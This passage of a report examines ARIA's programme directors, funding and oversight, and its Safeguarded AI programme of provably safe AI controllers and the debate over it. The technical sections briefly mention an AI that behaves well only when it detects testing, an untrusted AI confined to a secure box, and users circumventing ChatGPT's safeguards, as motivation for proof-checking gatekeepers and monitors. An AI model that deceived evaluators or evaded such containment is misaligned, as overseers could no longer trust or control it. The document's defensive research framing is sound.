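Directors join for three years, with a possible extension of two. They must pass national security vetting and have the right to work in Britain, and ARIA can sponsor a visa. In the first and third weeks of each month, they spend at least three days at ARIA's headquarters in King's Cross, London, alongside the other directors. They spend much of their remaining time travelling to research teams around the country.

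ARIA gives every director in an intake the same pay package so that people from different careers and stages of life can treat each other as equals. A committee of the board advises on the amount. The remuneration report in ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025—26* (2026) gives no separate figure for programme directors, but the median employee earned £92,925 in the year to March 2026, and the employee at the 75th percentile earned £140,000. ARIA's job advert *Science and Technology Lead* offered £70,000 to £105,000 for the post of technical lead to a programme director, and a director presumably earns more.

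ARIA's five executives and 16 programme directors make up about a quarter of its 86 staff. If they are the best-paid people at the agency, £140,000 is a fair estimate of a director's pay. Markson (2026), in *High earners list published for first time in three years*, reports that the chief executive, Gur, had a salary of £380,000 to £385,000, the twelfth highest on the government's list of officials paid over £174,000 and the highest of anyone outside the state's commercial enterprises.

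A uniform salary is simple and hard to manipulate, but it makes some kinds of candidate much easier to attract than others. It is a pay rise for a young academic and may be a large cut for a senior engineer at a technology company. The problem is likely to be worst in fields where industry pays best, such as AI.

### What a director decides, and who else must agree

A new director first spends several months visiting universities, companies, charities and government bodies to find out what is possible and what is missing, a stage ARIA calls discovery. ARIA sets targets for the mix of people directors consult. Of the eight programmes for which it issued a first call in 2025–26, six met the gender target but only three met the geography target. ARIA calls the shortfalls marginal. It now expects the next directors to spend time in every region and nation of the UK.

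As soon as a director has a programme thesis, a document setting out what the programme would bet on and why, ARIA publishes it and invites comments through an online form. The comments can change the plan. For example, Mark Symes, whose programme studies ways of cooling the climate, added a committee of outside experts to oversee the work and strict rules on which experiments teams could propose.

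The director then asks for a budget and permission to launch, in a request that must address the programme's ethical and social questions. ARIA's executives set minimum standards for approval, which they revised in 2025–26 after adding "programme selection and challenge" to the agency's list of top strategic risks. ARIA had recruited its first chief technology officer, Antony Rowstron, in June 2025 to strengthen this scrutiny. Nine months later he moved to a new role promoting AI in research, and ARIA began looking for a chief science and technology officer.

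An approved programme opens with a call for proposals. ARIA (2024) set out the selection process as follows.

Applicants first send a concept paper of up to three pages. ARIA staff check the applicant's identity, national security risks, conflicts of interest and the paper's format, and a technical member of staff rejects papers that are clearly off topic. The programme director and at least one outside reviewer judge the rest. The director then recommends which applicants to encourage to submit a full proposal, and the chief executive approves the recommendations. A discouraged applicant can still submit one, but knows that it is unlikely to succeed.

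The director and at least three other experts, two of them from outside ARIA, assess each full proposal. At least one reviewer must be based in the UK. The reviewers score each criterion and the proposal as a whole, but the overall score is a judgement and not an average. ARIA expects a good proposal to be excellent in some respects and weaker in others. No reviewer can advance or reject an applicant.

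After discussing the proposals with the reviewers, the programme director selects a set of projects that should work as a whole. The director defends the selection at a formal meeting, where colleagues check that the process was fair and that the choices fit the programme's aims. The director can then make changes before the chief executive gives final approval.

The director therefore recommends and the chief executive decides. This is close to what ministers described in 2021, and stricter than ARIA's statements about autonomy might suggest. How much control directors have in practice depends heavily on how often the chief executive refuses, which is not clear from the published process. Their main power is to overrule reviewers. Most funders reject proposals with poor review scores, but an ARIA director can select one if the chief executive accepts the case for it. Goldstein and Kearney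 found that ARPA-E's managers, who have the same freedom, often use it.

A director with a real or apparent conflict of interest takes no part in decisions about that applicant and cannot see the proposal, and another programme director leads the evaluation. Reviewers must be free of conflicts and sign confidentiality agreements. Directors must declare any outside roles they keep, agree a plan for handling them, and suspend research or affiliations that could conflict with their programme. These rules partly answer Carol Monaghan's question about how to stop money going to people with connections, as does ARIA's use of open competitions, which the 2022 Act does not require. ARIA's (2025) list of awards for spring 2025 records competitions for a £9.9 million contract with the Shadow Robot Company and an £8 million grant to the University of Manchester, among others.

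The conflict-of-interest rules work less well in small fields, where a director who knows the subject well enough to run a programme has usually worked with, or competed against, many of the people who apply. A director's loyalty to a school of thought is much harder to correct for than a declared link to one applicant, and ARIA hires directors partly for the strength of their convictions.

Once projects are running, the director reviews each team every quarter and rates it red, amber or green. The director asks whether the project can still contribute to the programme and whether the team is working intensely enough. Suraj Bramhavar, whose programme aims to make AI hardware much cheaper, decided within six months that two of his projects were not what he had expected, and ARIA moved to close them. Gur told MPs that the agency celebrates red ratings because they mean it is learning.

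Two closures are weak evidence of ruthlessness at an agency with more than 200 teams, although most of the teams had only recently started. ARIA seems to share this concern, as its annual report lists "portfolio management too passive" as a new strategic risk. In 2025–26 it introduced yearly reviews of whole programmes and benchmarks for comparing projects. It spent £152 million of the £184 million that Parliament had authorised for that year. ARIA argues that it should not try to spend up to its limit because directors need to move money as evidence comes in. That policy is reasonable, but delays in starting projects would also lead to an underspend.

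**Ethics.** A committee of ARIA's board reviews ethical and social questions, and outside advisers help directors with them. None of them can stop a project. When Allison Gardner, a Labour MP, asked whether the committee overseeing the climate-cooling programme could say "stop", Gur said it had deliberately not been given that power. Like DARPA, he thought committees with the final say would be too cautious. The climate committee can see everything about the projects and advised Gur on which to fund. It can also raise concerns publicly at any time without asking ARIA.

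Gardner pointed out that many people who work on AI ethics want a definite point when somebody decides whether to go ahead. Gur's reply is more convincing for ordinary research than for experiments that could harm people who never agreed to them. An outdoor test in the atmosphere has effects beyond the teams taking part, and a public warning may come too late. ETC Group, a campaign organisation, argues that ARIA's support for research on reflecting sunlight away from the Earth defies international moratoria. Members of the public can request information about such projects under the Environmental Information Regulations, which cover ARIA although freedom of information law does not. According to Hansard's *ARIA* (2025), the agency publishes its answers to every request made under these regulations.

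### The job at ARIA and at DARPA

Fisher was a DARPA program manager and later ran the agency's Information Innovation Office, which oversees many program managers. The table compares the DARPA program manager role with ARIA's programme director role.

| | ARIA programme director | DARPA program manager |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Three years, with a possible two more | Usually three to five years, at most six |
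| Recruitment | In groups of eight, with a shared start date | Individually, as managers leave |
| Pay | The same for everyone in an intake | Varies from person to person |
| Money | About £50 million per programme | Often tens of millions of dollars per programme |
| Permission to launch | ARIA's executives, after public comment on the thesis | Director and deputy director, after a pitch to the Tech Council |
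| Choice of projects | Director recommends, chief executive approves | Manager picks teams with advice from government specialists |
| Main customer | None | US Department of Defense |
| Freedom of information law | Exempt | Applies |

The difference in funding is larger than it appears in the table. On Fisher's 2021 figures, DARPA had about $35 million a year for each program manager. An ARIA director who spends £50 million over three to five years has between £10 million and £17 million a year. ARIA also has far fewer directors, so each of the 16 is responsible for about 6% of the agency's portfolio, compared with 1% for each program manager at DARPA. A poor appointment therefore does more damage at ARIA, and one great success would change its whole record.

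DARPA can also borrow academics under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The university keeps paying the academic's salary, DARPA reimburses it, and the academic can return to their job afterwards. ARIA accepts secondments too, but in 2024 it told candidates that they could not keep even a part-time post with their university or employer. The 80% option in the 2026 advert may make the job easier for people who also have a laboratory to run.

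ARIA's directors publish their plans earlier than DARPA's managers, who publish a call only after a programme is approved. ARIA publishes the thesis while the director can still change it, so critics can find mistakes before the agency commits the money.

ARIA's lack of a customer affects the directors' job most, because they have to find users themselves. They get help from "activation partners", nine investors, engineering firms and other organisations that support researchers and new companies. One of them, Amodo Design, builds prototypes for more than 55 teams. In 2026 ARIA was also recruiting a chief translation officer to get results into use. These arrangements mainly suit technologies that a start-up can sell.

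### Short terms and long programmes

ARIA's *Term-limited by design* repeats DARPA's argument that short terms bring urgency and new ideas. In it, Fisher writes that "a time limit accelerates your ambition and forces you to be decisive". ARIA adds that directors later return to their own fields with the experience to tackle bigger problems.

ARIA's evidence that fixed terms make directors work faster comes from its own staff. Their testimony is believable, especially that of Fisher, who has worked under such a limit. But directors also have large budgets, considerable freedom and a strong personal interest in their subject, any of which could explain a fast pace. The second intake did move quickly. Within a year of its arrival in April 2025, directors had programmes in six of the eight areas ARIA had given the new group, but nobody knows how long they would have taken with permanent contracts.

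The main objection is that research takes longer than a director's term. The first directors joined in October 2023, so their initial three years ended in October 2026. The Shadow Robot Company's contract, under the programme that Read designed, began at the end of April 2025 and runs for 46 months, until early 2029. Half of the director's initial term had passed before the contract began, and even a director who stayed for the full five years would leave before it ended. Manchester's grant for work on synthetic plants lasts until spring 2028, also well beyond the first three years.

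This kind of deadline puts pressure on the director early on, when they have to find an idea, win approval and choose the teams. It hurries the research itself much less, because the teams' contracts continue whoever is in charge. It could also encourage a director to favour projects that will show results soon, although ARIA exists to fund ideas that might take much longer. Gardner raised a similar problem in 2025 with witnesses giving evidence to MPs. She said that someone doing radical work may only just have got the apparatus working after three years, and then has to spend time looking for new money.

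Gur answered that ARIA's programmes run for three to five years by default and that one programme will rarely solve the whole problem. A second or third can follow if the first goes well. Clifford added that ARIA does not want researchers to depend on a single funder. Two members of the first intake have gone on to further work in their areas. Jacques Carolan is leading a second programme, on treating the brain without surgery through the skull, and Bramhavar is leading a £50 million laboratory where start-ups can test AI hardware in complete systems. Both cases support Gur's answer, but they don't show that a new person can carry on equally well, because the original director stayed each time.

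ARIA responds to that concern by saying that it designs programmes to outlive their founders. DARPA's HACMS programme offers some support for this. Fisher left halfway through, and the helicopter still withstood its attackers at the end. At ARIA, Dalrymple handed Safeguarded AI to Ammann after almost three years. She had been its science and technology lead from the start, so she already knew the subject. ARIA advertises at least some of these technical posts as permanent, and the people in them may provide much of the continuity that directors do not.

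However, ARIA paused work on a programme about tools to help societies make complicated decisions when Nicole Wheeler, who was developing it, went on extended leave. At that stage, the plans for a programme are mainly known to its director. The same annual report lists changes of key staff as a new operational risk, which ARIA is trying to reduce by writing down how its critical teams work. Turnover seems manageable once a programme has a budget, teams and an experienced deputy, and much more harmful before then. A successor also won't know why a director chose one team over another unless somebody has recorded the reasons, although DARPA sees a benefit in losing institutional memory.

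### Assessments of ARIA in 2025 and 2026

In the year to March 2026, ARIA issued first calls for eight new programmes, one more than its target, which brought the total to 15. Its active research agreements were worth £514 million, and its research spending rose from £16.5 million to £128.5 million. These figures measure activity, not results. Fisher's clearest example of a result in the annual report is a battery for observing the Arctic, which a team took from concept to working prototype in three months. She writes that the usual funding routes could have taken up to four years, but that is a guess.

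The Comptroller and Auditor General found that the accounts were sound and that ARIA had spent its money as Parliament intended. Internal auditors gave three areas their highest rating and gave ARIA's handling of diversity among job applicants the second-highest, "moderate" assurance. Passing these audits does not show that ARIA funds good research. An outside review of how well the board works is under way, and ARIA will include the findings in its next annual report.

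MPs were generally friendly when they questioned Gur and Clifford in September 2025, before any ARIA programme had been completed. Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, called the people ARIA had attracted and the range of its programmes "very impressive". Her colleagues' harder questions were about ethics, failure and the length of funding.

The House of Lords science committee was tougher a year later. Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026) reports that Paul Drayson, a former science minister, asked Fisher why most of the activation partners were American. He feared that they would become "acquisition partners" who helped investors abroad to buy the best of ARIA's inventions. Fisher replied that the partners had to set up in Britain and invest the money there, and that a young company's survival mattered more than where its investors came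 from. ARIA's conditions keep the work it pays for in Britain, but they can't control who will own the companies later, which was Drayson's concern. Fisher accepted this, saying that keeping companies in the country was a job for the whole British system and not for ARIA alone.

Peers also asked about the regions. Fisher admitted that "we are not where we want to be", and the figures for 2025–26 bear her out:

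| Where the money went | Share of research awards by value |
|---|---|
| London | 31.5% |
| East of England (including Cambridge) | 27.6% |
| Outside the UK | 14.6% |
| North West | 8.9% |
| South East (including Oxford) | 8.5% |
| Yorkshire and the Humber | 3.1% |
| South West | 2.2% |
| Scotland | 1.9% |
| West Midlands | 1.0% |
| North East | 0.7% |

Wales and Northern Ireland do not appear in ARIA's regional breakdown of funding. London, the East and the South East together received about four fifths of the money that stayed in Britain. Under the 2022 Act, ARIA must consider benefits to the country, but it has no regional quota, and a director looking for the best team will often find it where British science is already strongest. Decades of earlier funding may be as much to blame for the imbalance as ARIA. Still, any directors who consulted too narrow a range of places during discovery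 probably missed some good teams elsewhere.

Fisher told the committee that the main difference from DARPA was that "Aria still has to prove its existence", though she thought it was on track for the same kind of success. Gur had said in 2024 that he expected visible evidence, such as private investment in the new fields, within the ten years for which the Act protects the agency. On that timetable, 2026 would be too early to judge ARIA, and several groups of directors will have served before anyone can tell whether it chose them well.

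Clifford had resigned as chair before Fisher appeared. Critics accused him of a conflict of interest for taking a senior role at Anthropic, the American AI company, while he chaired a public agency that funds AI research. Ministers had reappointed him a year earlier for a term ending in August 2030. Fisher said that she understood the concern, that ARIA had played no part in the decision, and that its chair must not have a conflict that hinders the agency. A programme director with a link to one applicant can hand that proposal to a colleague. The chair oversees the whole agency, and by 2026 so much of its work involved AI that Clifford would have found it much harder to step aside from individual decisions.

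## The 2024 plan: AI that must prove its output is safe

David Dalrymple published the thesis for Safeguarded AI in February 2024, four months after he joined ARIA, but he had most of the idea before he arrived. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, he had already spent five years working out how mathematics could make AI reliable.

In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a new way to use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Where mistakes are dangerous, a frontier model would produce a narrower controller for one job, such as balancing a power grid, rather than do the job itself. It would also produce a mathematical proof that the controller was safe enough. A "gatekeeper", built with AI's help, would allow the controller to be used only after checking the proof.

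### Two aims

The first aim was to show that frontier AI can create economic value under such guarantees. Dalrymple wanted a convincing demonstration by the end of the programme in at least one narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. The AI had to outperform existing operations and cope better when things went wrong. He suggested electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and the way 5G masts aim and share out their signals.

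The second aim was to build agreement that companies and governments should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. In *Safeguarded AI*, her 2026 replacement for Dalrymple's thesis, Ammann describes this agreement as the intended result of the demonstrations.

Dalrymple used game theory to explain how one could lead to the other. Suppose rival countries or companies can either use superhuman AI freely or join a pact to use it only inside systems with guarantees until the world has good defences against rogue AI. Their choice depends on how many years that takes and how much of the profit from unrestricted use they can still earn in the meantime. If the pact lasts for decades and earns almost nothing, nobody wants it. If it is somewhat shorter or more profitable, all would gain from it, but each would gain more by breaking it (a prisoner's dilemma). If the terms are better still, each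 does best by keeping to the pact as long as the others do (a stag hunt).

In 2024, Dalrymple put the general view at 30 years and 3% of the profit, which gives nobody a reason to join the pact. He hoped that a successful programme would change that view to 13 years and 6%, and suggested that the reality might be 10 years and 20%. In his model, either of these last two pairs of figures makes the pact a stag hunt. The figures are only illustrative. The argument also assumes that success with one power grid or supply chain would change people's minds about superhuman AI in general, which is a much broader claim than a single demonstration could support.

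### Why testing was not enough

AI developers mainly relied on two kinds of test. In an evaluation, they give a model a fixed set of prompts and estimate how often its answers are unsafe. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst answers they can. Dalrymple argued that both can show a model is dangerous but give little assurance that it is safe. Users will try prompts that no tester thought of. They also write software that calls a model repeatedly and feeds its answers back to it, which multiplies the situations a tester would have to cover.

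Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of testing. They add that an AI could recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Test results can also go out of date. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without trouble probably has a low failure rate, but other drivers may later learn that it always gives way and start to cut in front of it.

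Dalrymple wanted a guarantee of the form "for every starting condition in this infinite family, the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most *p*". Whereas an evaluation averages over a finite list of prompts, this guarantee covers every case, as the proof of seL4 does. But the guarantee allows a small chance of failure because the physical world is uncertain.

### From world model to backup controller

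The work would begin with a world model, a mathematical description of how the controller's surroundings behave. For a power grid, it would describe how voltages respond to switches, how demand varies and how often lines fail. Scientists and engineers would write the world model. AI models of roughly human ability would help by reading scientific papers, spreadsheets, engineering drawings and sensor data, then proposing additions. People would review every change before accepting it, as programmers review each other's code.

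The model would have to cover two kinds of uncertainty. Engineers can estimate the probability that a transformer fails this year, but they can't reliably estimate the probability of what a driver or an attacker will do. This second kind is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. Dalrymple proposed describing a whole class of possible models and requiring the guarantee to hold for all of them. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and proving safety in each case, so that nobody has to predict what the person will do. However, a controller that must be safe whatever anyone does may have to be so cautious that it can't do much.

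The same people would then write the specification. The specification for seL4 concerns only the software, but one for a grid controller has to cover what happens to the grid and to the people who depend on it. Dalrymple's example sets a limit of one in 10,000 on the probability that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Accidents that would have happened anyway therefore don't count against the controller. This specification alone would be too weak for a power grid, because if doing nothing causes a blackout, a controller that causes the same blackout has harmed nobody by this definition. The specification would also need to require the controller to keep the power on, just as the specification of a sorting program must rule out an empty list.

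Next, a much more powerful AI would train the controller and look for a proof certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. If the search found a situation in which the controller broke the specification, the AI would use that situation to train the controller further. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a later call for proposals, describes the more powerful AI as unsafe to deploy directly and confined to a secure "box", from which only the controller and its certificate come out. The certificate would also have to show that the solution is unique. ARIA does not explain this condition, but it presumably stops an untrustworthy AI from choosing a solution that meets the specification while serving some other purpose.

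A small program would then check the certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a proof checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code. The design depends on this check because the proof comes from an AI that nobody should trust. People have to trust the checker, the world model and the specification, and Dalrymple wanted people to audit the last two. If the world model and specification are correct, a devious AI could refuse to produce a proof but could not get a false one accepted.

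Finally, the controller would start work with a monitor and a backup. Dalrymple took one version of this arrangement from a design called the black-box simplex architecture. Before the main controller carries out an action, a fast verifier checks whether the backup controller could still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If the verifier cannot show this in time, the backup takes over. This is safe because the verifier showed, one step earlier, that the backup could recover from the current state. The backup has to keep the system safe, but it doesn't have to do the rest of the job well.

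A second monitor would compare sensor readings with what the world model allows. When they disagree, the proof no longer applies, and the backup should take over before anything goes wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how this might work in a self-driving car. In the conditions its designers modelled, the car has to obey a full rulebook in which some rules outrank others. Outside those conditions, the backup has to obey only a smaller set of core safety rules, and the backup's proof relies on weaker assumptions about the road. This arrangement suits a car, which can usually pull over, but is harder to apply to a power grid or an aircraft in flight, which have no simple way to stop safely.

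### The framework paper and its levels of rigour

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* appeared in May 2024, three months after the thesis. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, as well as Dalrymple and Ammann. The paper gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to any approach that combines a world model, a specification and a verifier to produce a quantitative guarantee. Safeguarded AI was one such approach.

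The definition has three conditions. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The world model must cover every future effect of the AI that matters to the specification, erring on the side of caution where possible.

These conditions allow many designs, so Dalrymple and colleagues ranked the possible versions of each component by how much safety each version would give if it worked.

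| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | No model; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have audited in full | No model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0 to 7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | Everything people might want, in every context |
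| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: a tool that searches automatically for inputs that fool the system | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

A sorting program can meet the highest level for world models because the proof that it sorts correctly needs no model of outside conditions such as the weather. Most physical systems need at least level 2, where an AI learns models of cause and effect and people test them against models from the scientific literature. At level 4, mathematicians would prove that the model follows from the laws of physics. Engineers can mix levels, using a rigorous model for a sensor and a looser one for the people around it.

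One objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The model can also include the chance that it is wrong. If that chance is at most 0.1% at each step, a proof about 100 steps holds in reality with a probability of at least 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 90%. Small errors therefore accumulate quickly, and the calculation needs a reliable estimate of the error at each step, which is often the hardest thing to know. Critics have raised both problems since 2024.

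Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier samples possible situations and gives a limit on how far off its estimate could be when it stops. At level 9, it proves an upper limit on the probability of failure. They consider this sufficient for formal proofs even if no human can follow them.

When Dalrymple revised the programme thesis in August 2024, he also accepted verifiers at level 7. A level 7 verifier concentrates its search where it expects failures. Its estimate of the risk would become correct if it ran forever, but nobody knows how wrong the estimate is when the search stops after a finite time. Dalrymple was not sure that AI would find enough real proofs, so accepting these estimates as well made the plan more likely to produce something. But a level 7 gatekeeper provides a well-informed estimate, which is a "guarantee"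 only in a loose sense.

### How a certificate works

A machine's temperature has levels from 0 to 10. At each step it rises by one level with probability 1/3 and falls by one with probability 2/3. At level 0 the machine stops safely, and at level 10 it fails. These rules are the world model. The specification requires that a machine starting at level 3 have less than a 1% chance of ever failing.

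The certificate is the function V(x) = 2<sup>x−10</sup>, which gives every level x a danger score. The score is 1 at level 10 and halves with each level down, so it is 1/128 at level 3 and 1/1,024 at level 0. A checker has to confirm that V is never negative, that it equals 1 at failure, and that it never rises on average. The first two are obvious. For the third, a step up doubles the score and a step down halves it, so the average score after the next step is

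(1/3) × 2V(x) + (2/3) × ½V(x) = (2/3 + 1/3) × V(x) = V(x).

The average stays the same. At level 3, for example, the score is 8/1,024. After one step it is either 16/1,024 or 4/1,024, and the second is twice as likely, so the average is still (16 + 4 + 4)/3 = 8 parts in 1,024.

If the average score cannot rise in one step, it cannot rise over any number of steps. So if many machines all start at level 3, their average score never exceeds 1/128. Every machine that fails has a score of 1 and no score is negative, so the average is at least the fraction of machines that have failed. The chance of failure is therefore at most 1/128, or about 0.78%, and the machine meets the specification.

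The true figure is a little lower, because machines that stop safely keep a score of 1/1,024 instead of zero. If p is the chance of failure, the final average is p + (1 − p)/1,024. Setting this equal to 1/128 gives p = 7/1,023, or about 0.68%. The certificate's figure therefore slightly overstates the risk, which is safer than understating it.

To check V, a person or a computer does one short calculation for each level from 1 to 9, without needing to know where V came from. A bad guess does no harm. The check would reject 3<sup>x−10</sup>, because the average score would rise by 22% at each step. The function 1.5<sup>x−10</sup> would pass, but it proves only that the chance of failure is at most 5.9%, which is too weak for this specification. Finding a certificate means searching all possible functions for one that never rises on average and is also low enough at the start. A little algebra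 is enough here, but a system with 20 such temperatures would have about 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> combinations of levels, and the voltages in a real grid vary continuously. No general method finds a good function for such a system, and failing to find one does not show that the system is unsafe.

The example also shows how a certificate handles uncertainty about the world. Suppose nobody knows the exact chance of a rise, but everyone is sure it never exceeds 1/3. V still never increases on average, so one certificate covers the whole class of models. But if the chance is really 0.4, V grows by 10% on average at each step and the proof no longer applies. The true chance of failure from level 3 is about 4.2%, more than five times the certified limit. The checker would still accept the certificate, because it checks the proof only against the world model. A monitor could catch the error by counting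 how often the temperature rises.

### How neural networks find certificates

Engineers have long used functions like V to prove that a system settles down. Ammann's main example is the Lyapunov function, which resembles the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl. If the energy keeps falling, engineers know the ball must end up at the bottom without calculating its path. They write such functions by hand for simple systems and can train a neural network to serve as V for complicated ones.

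In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) trained two neural networks together, a controller and a certificate, for systems with random disturbances. A verifier divides the system's possible states into small cells and tests the certificate at one point in each. Because the networks' outputs can change only so fast between neighbouring points, passing the test by a large enough margin at one point guarantees that the whole cell passes. Points that fail become new training examples, and the training and testing repeat until every cell passes. The method can also check an existing controller or repair one that fails.

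They call their certificate a reach-avoid supermartingale. A supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average, like the danger score above. "Reach-avoid" means that the system must reach a target while staying out of danger. V in the temperature example covers only the danger, so a machine that hovered at level 5 forever would pass, even though it never reaches its safe stop. A reach-avoid certificate rules this out because it must fall on average by at least a fixed amount until the system reaches the target.

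Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three control tasks, all far smaller than a power grid. When V is a neural network, checking it also takes far more computation than nine short sums, and the amount grows quickly with the number of quantities. With 100 divisions for each quantity, a system described by two quantities has 10,000 cells, and one described by six has a trillion. Checking V is still easier than finding it, because the search runs the verifier in every round.

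One remedy is to break a task into parts. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, 2023) trains a separate controller and certificate for each stage of a longer task, then joins them. The method was tested on a simulated journey through nine rooms. The chances of success multiply, so each stage needs a strong guarantee. Five stages that each succeed 95% of the time give only 77% overall, while five at 99% give 95%. The method therefore also needed a tighter formula for the probability of success that a certificate implies.

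Dalrymple cited both works in the thesis but wanted his proof language to accept many kinds of certificate, including the logical proofs that existing solvers produce and proofs that split a problem into cases. An AI could then combine whichever methods suited the problem.

### Three technical areas and £59 million

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas, each meant to answer a possible objection from sceptics. Scaffolding (TA1) addressed the objection that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. Machine learning (TA2) had to show that controllers with safety proofs could compete economically with those without them. Applications (TA3) addressed the objection that nobody would use such systems even if they worked.

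The scaffolding, a set of tools for writing world models and specifications and checking certificates, had four parts. Theory (TA1.1) would define a common mathematical language, because engineers describe grids, epidemics and supply chains in incompatible ways. Dalrymple wanted a model of an epidemic to connect to a model of the power grid, since a lockdown changes the demand for electricity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the first call for proposals, compares this ambition to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the basis of most modern databases. The backend (TA1.2) would turn the theory into professional software, and human-computer interfaces (TA1.3) would let experts who are not mathematicians use it. Sociotechnical integration (TA1.4) would study how the people affected could decide together what risks to accept.

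ARIA published the planned budgets in separate calls. The figures below for the backend, interfaces and sociotechnical work come from notices by Innovate UK Business Connect, a network that advertises research funding.

| Part of the programme | Planned funding | Planned recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Theory (TA1.1) | Up to £3.5 million for the first year, then about £1.9 million | 10 to 16 awards in the first phase |
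| Backend and interfaces (TA1.2 and TA1.3) | £14.2 million | 3 to 6 teams |
| Sociotechnical integration (TA1.4) | £3.4 million for the first phase | 2 to 6 teams |
| Machine learning (TA2) | £1 million for proposals, then £18 million | Up to 5 teams, then one organisation |
| Applications (TA3) | £5.4 million, then £8.2 million or £8.4 million | About 10 teams, then 2 to 4 |

These sums come to about £56 million of the £59 million budget. Scaffolding would get £23 million, machine learning £19 million and applications nearly £14 million. ARIA gave two different figures for the second phase of applications in the same document. It also planned a second phase of the sociotechnical work, which could account for some of the remaining £3 million.

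The £18 million for machine learning was by far the largest award. ARIA wanted one non-profit organisation to do all of this work under tight security, while the scaffolding teams published their tools as free, open-source software. Dalrymple's reason was that a method for making AI reliably meet any specification would also work for harmful ones. The organisation therefore needed strict rules on what to release and a board whose only mission was to ensure that the benefits clearly exceeded the risks. ARIA warned that it might fund nobody if no proposal was convincing enough.

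The applications teams had to choose problems that scientists already understood and could predict, but that were too complex for existing methods. Safety also had to be the main obstacle to using AI. The call for these teams, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), excluded verified software, which had become the programme's main work by 2026. In 2024, ARIA considered the field highly suitable for a simple gatekeeper, but thought it did not need the agency's help because AI researchers already saw the work as possible and valuable.

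The theorists had to define the language before programmers could build the backend. The machine-learning organisation needed the backend to check its proofs and the interfaces to work with human experts. The applications teams needed everything, but they also had to supply the test problems ARIA would use to judge the machine learning. Dalrymple first meant to recruit the applications teams last. After public comments on the thesis, he moved their first phase to directly after theory, so that the others would know early what users needed. During that phase, the applications teams would write their models and specifications by hand.

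ARIA began with theory because, according to its first call, most of the thesis depended on that work succeeding. It expected the theorists to change direction as they learned, and planned to judge them partly by how much they used each other's results. They would begin with many separate problems, then combine their answers in one reference document about as long as a dissertation.

By April 2025, ARIA had set out the following timetable for the rest of the programme:

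| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | The machine-learning organisation approves the requirements for the backend and interfaces |
| July 2026 | ARIA narrows the applications to between two and four fields |
| September 2026 | The theorists hand over the full definition of the language |
| August or September 2027 | The backend and interfaces are complete |
| End of 2027 | The applications teams deliver products or real pilot deployments |

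This left the applications teams only three or four months with the finished tools before they had to deliver something that a grid operator or drug manufacturer could use. They could use prototypes earlier, but in a safety-critical industry, approval alone can take longer than three or four months. Programmers also had to agree on the requirements for the backend four months before they received the full definition of the language it would implement.

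The plan also relied heavily on the one organisation that did not yet exist. This organisation had to train the AI, approve the requirements, work with the applications teams and take over maintaining the code in 2027. ARIA planned to accept full proposals until 1 October 2025. That left the organisation about two years, and it might first have to hire staff and build secure facilities. In November 2025, before awarding the £18 million, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it would no longer invest in specialised AI of this kind.

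## Can such guarantees hold in the real world? The debate since 2024

Guaranteed safe AI soon met two detailed critiques. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argued that nobody would soon prove strong claims about how AI behaves in the physical world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool with about a million users, made a similar case in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Nora Ammann replied to both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She claimed only that the approach deserved serious investment, not that it would succeed, which is a much weaker claim than the word "guaranteed" suggests.

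### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson's main objection is that a proof is about symbols, and the physical world may not match them. Engineers used formal verification to show that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the physical landing or what would happen if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about a fifth of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk. Despite huge investment in self-driving cars, none comes with a proof that it will not crash.

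He also doubted that anyone could collect the data. To predict exactly what a new virus does to a person, scientists would have to simulate a whole body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

Ammann answered that a model can be accurate without being exact. The claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. The model has to allow for everything that can happen, and also allowing for things that can't happen does not make it less safe. She suggested that scientists could show that a virus cannot infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, to confirm that no pair would let the virus in. This would be far less work than simulating a body, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

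Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the framework paper, proposed in a comment on Ammann's reply that a safety board list the permitted DNA sequences and that engineers prove a synthesis machine can make nothing else. That looks achievable, but the board would still have to decide which sequences are safe. Dalrymple and colleagues had imagined a more ambitious system, an AI that could verify the risk of any given sequence, and Dickson's criticism of that idea is fair.

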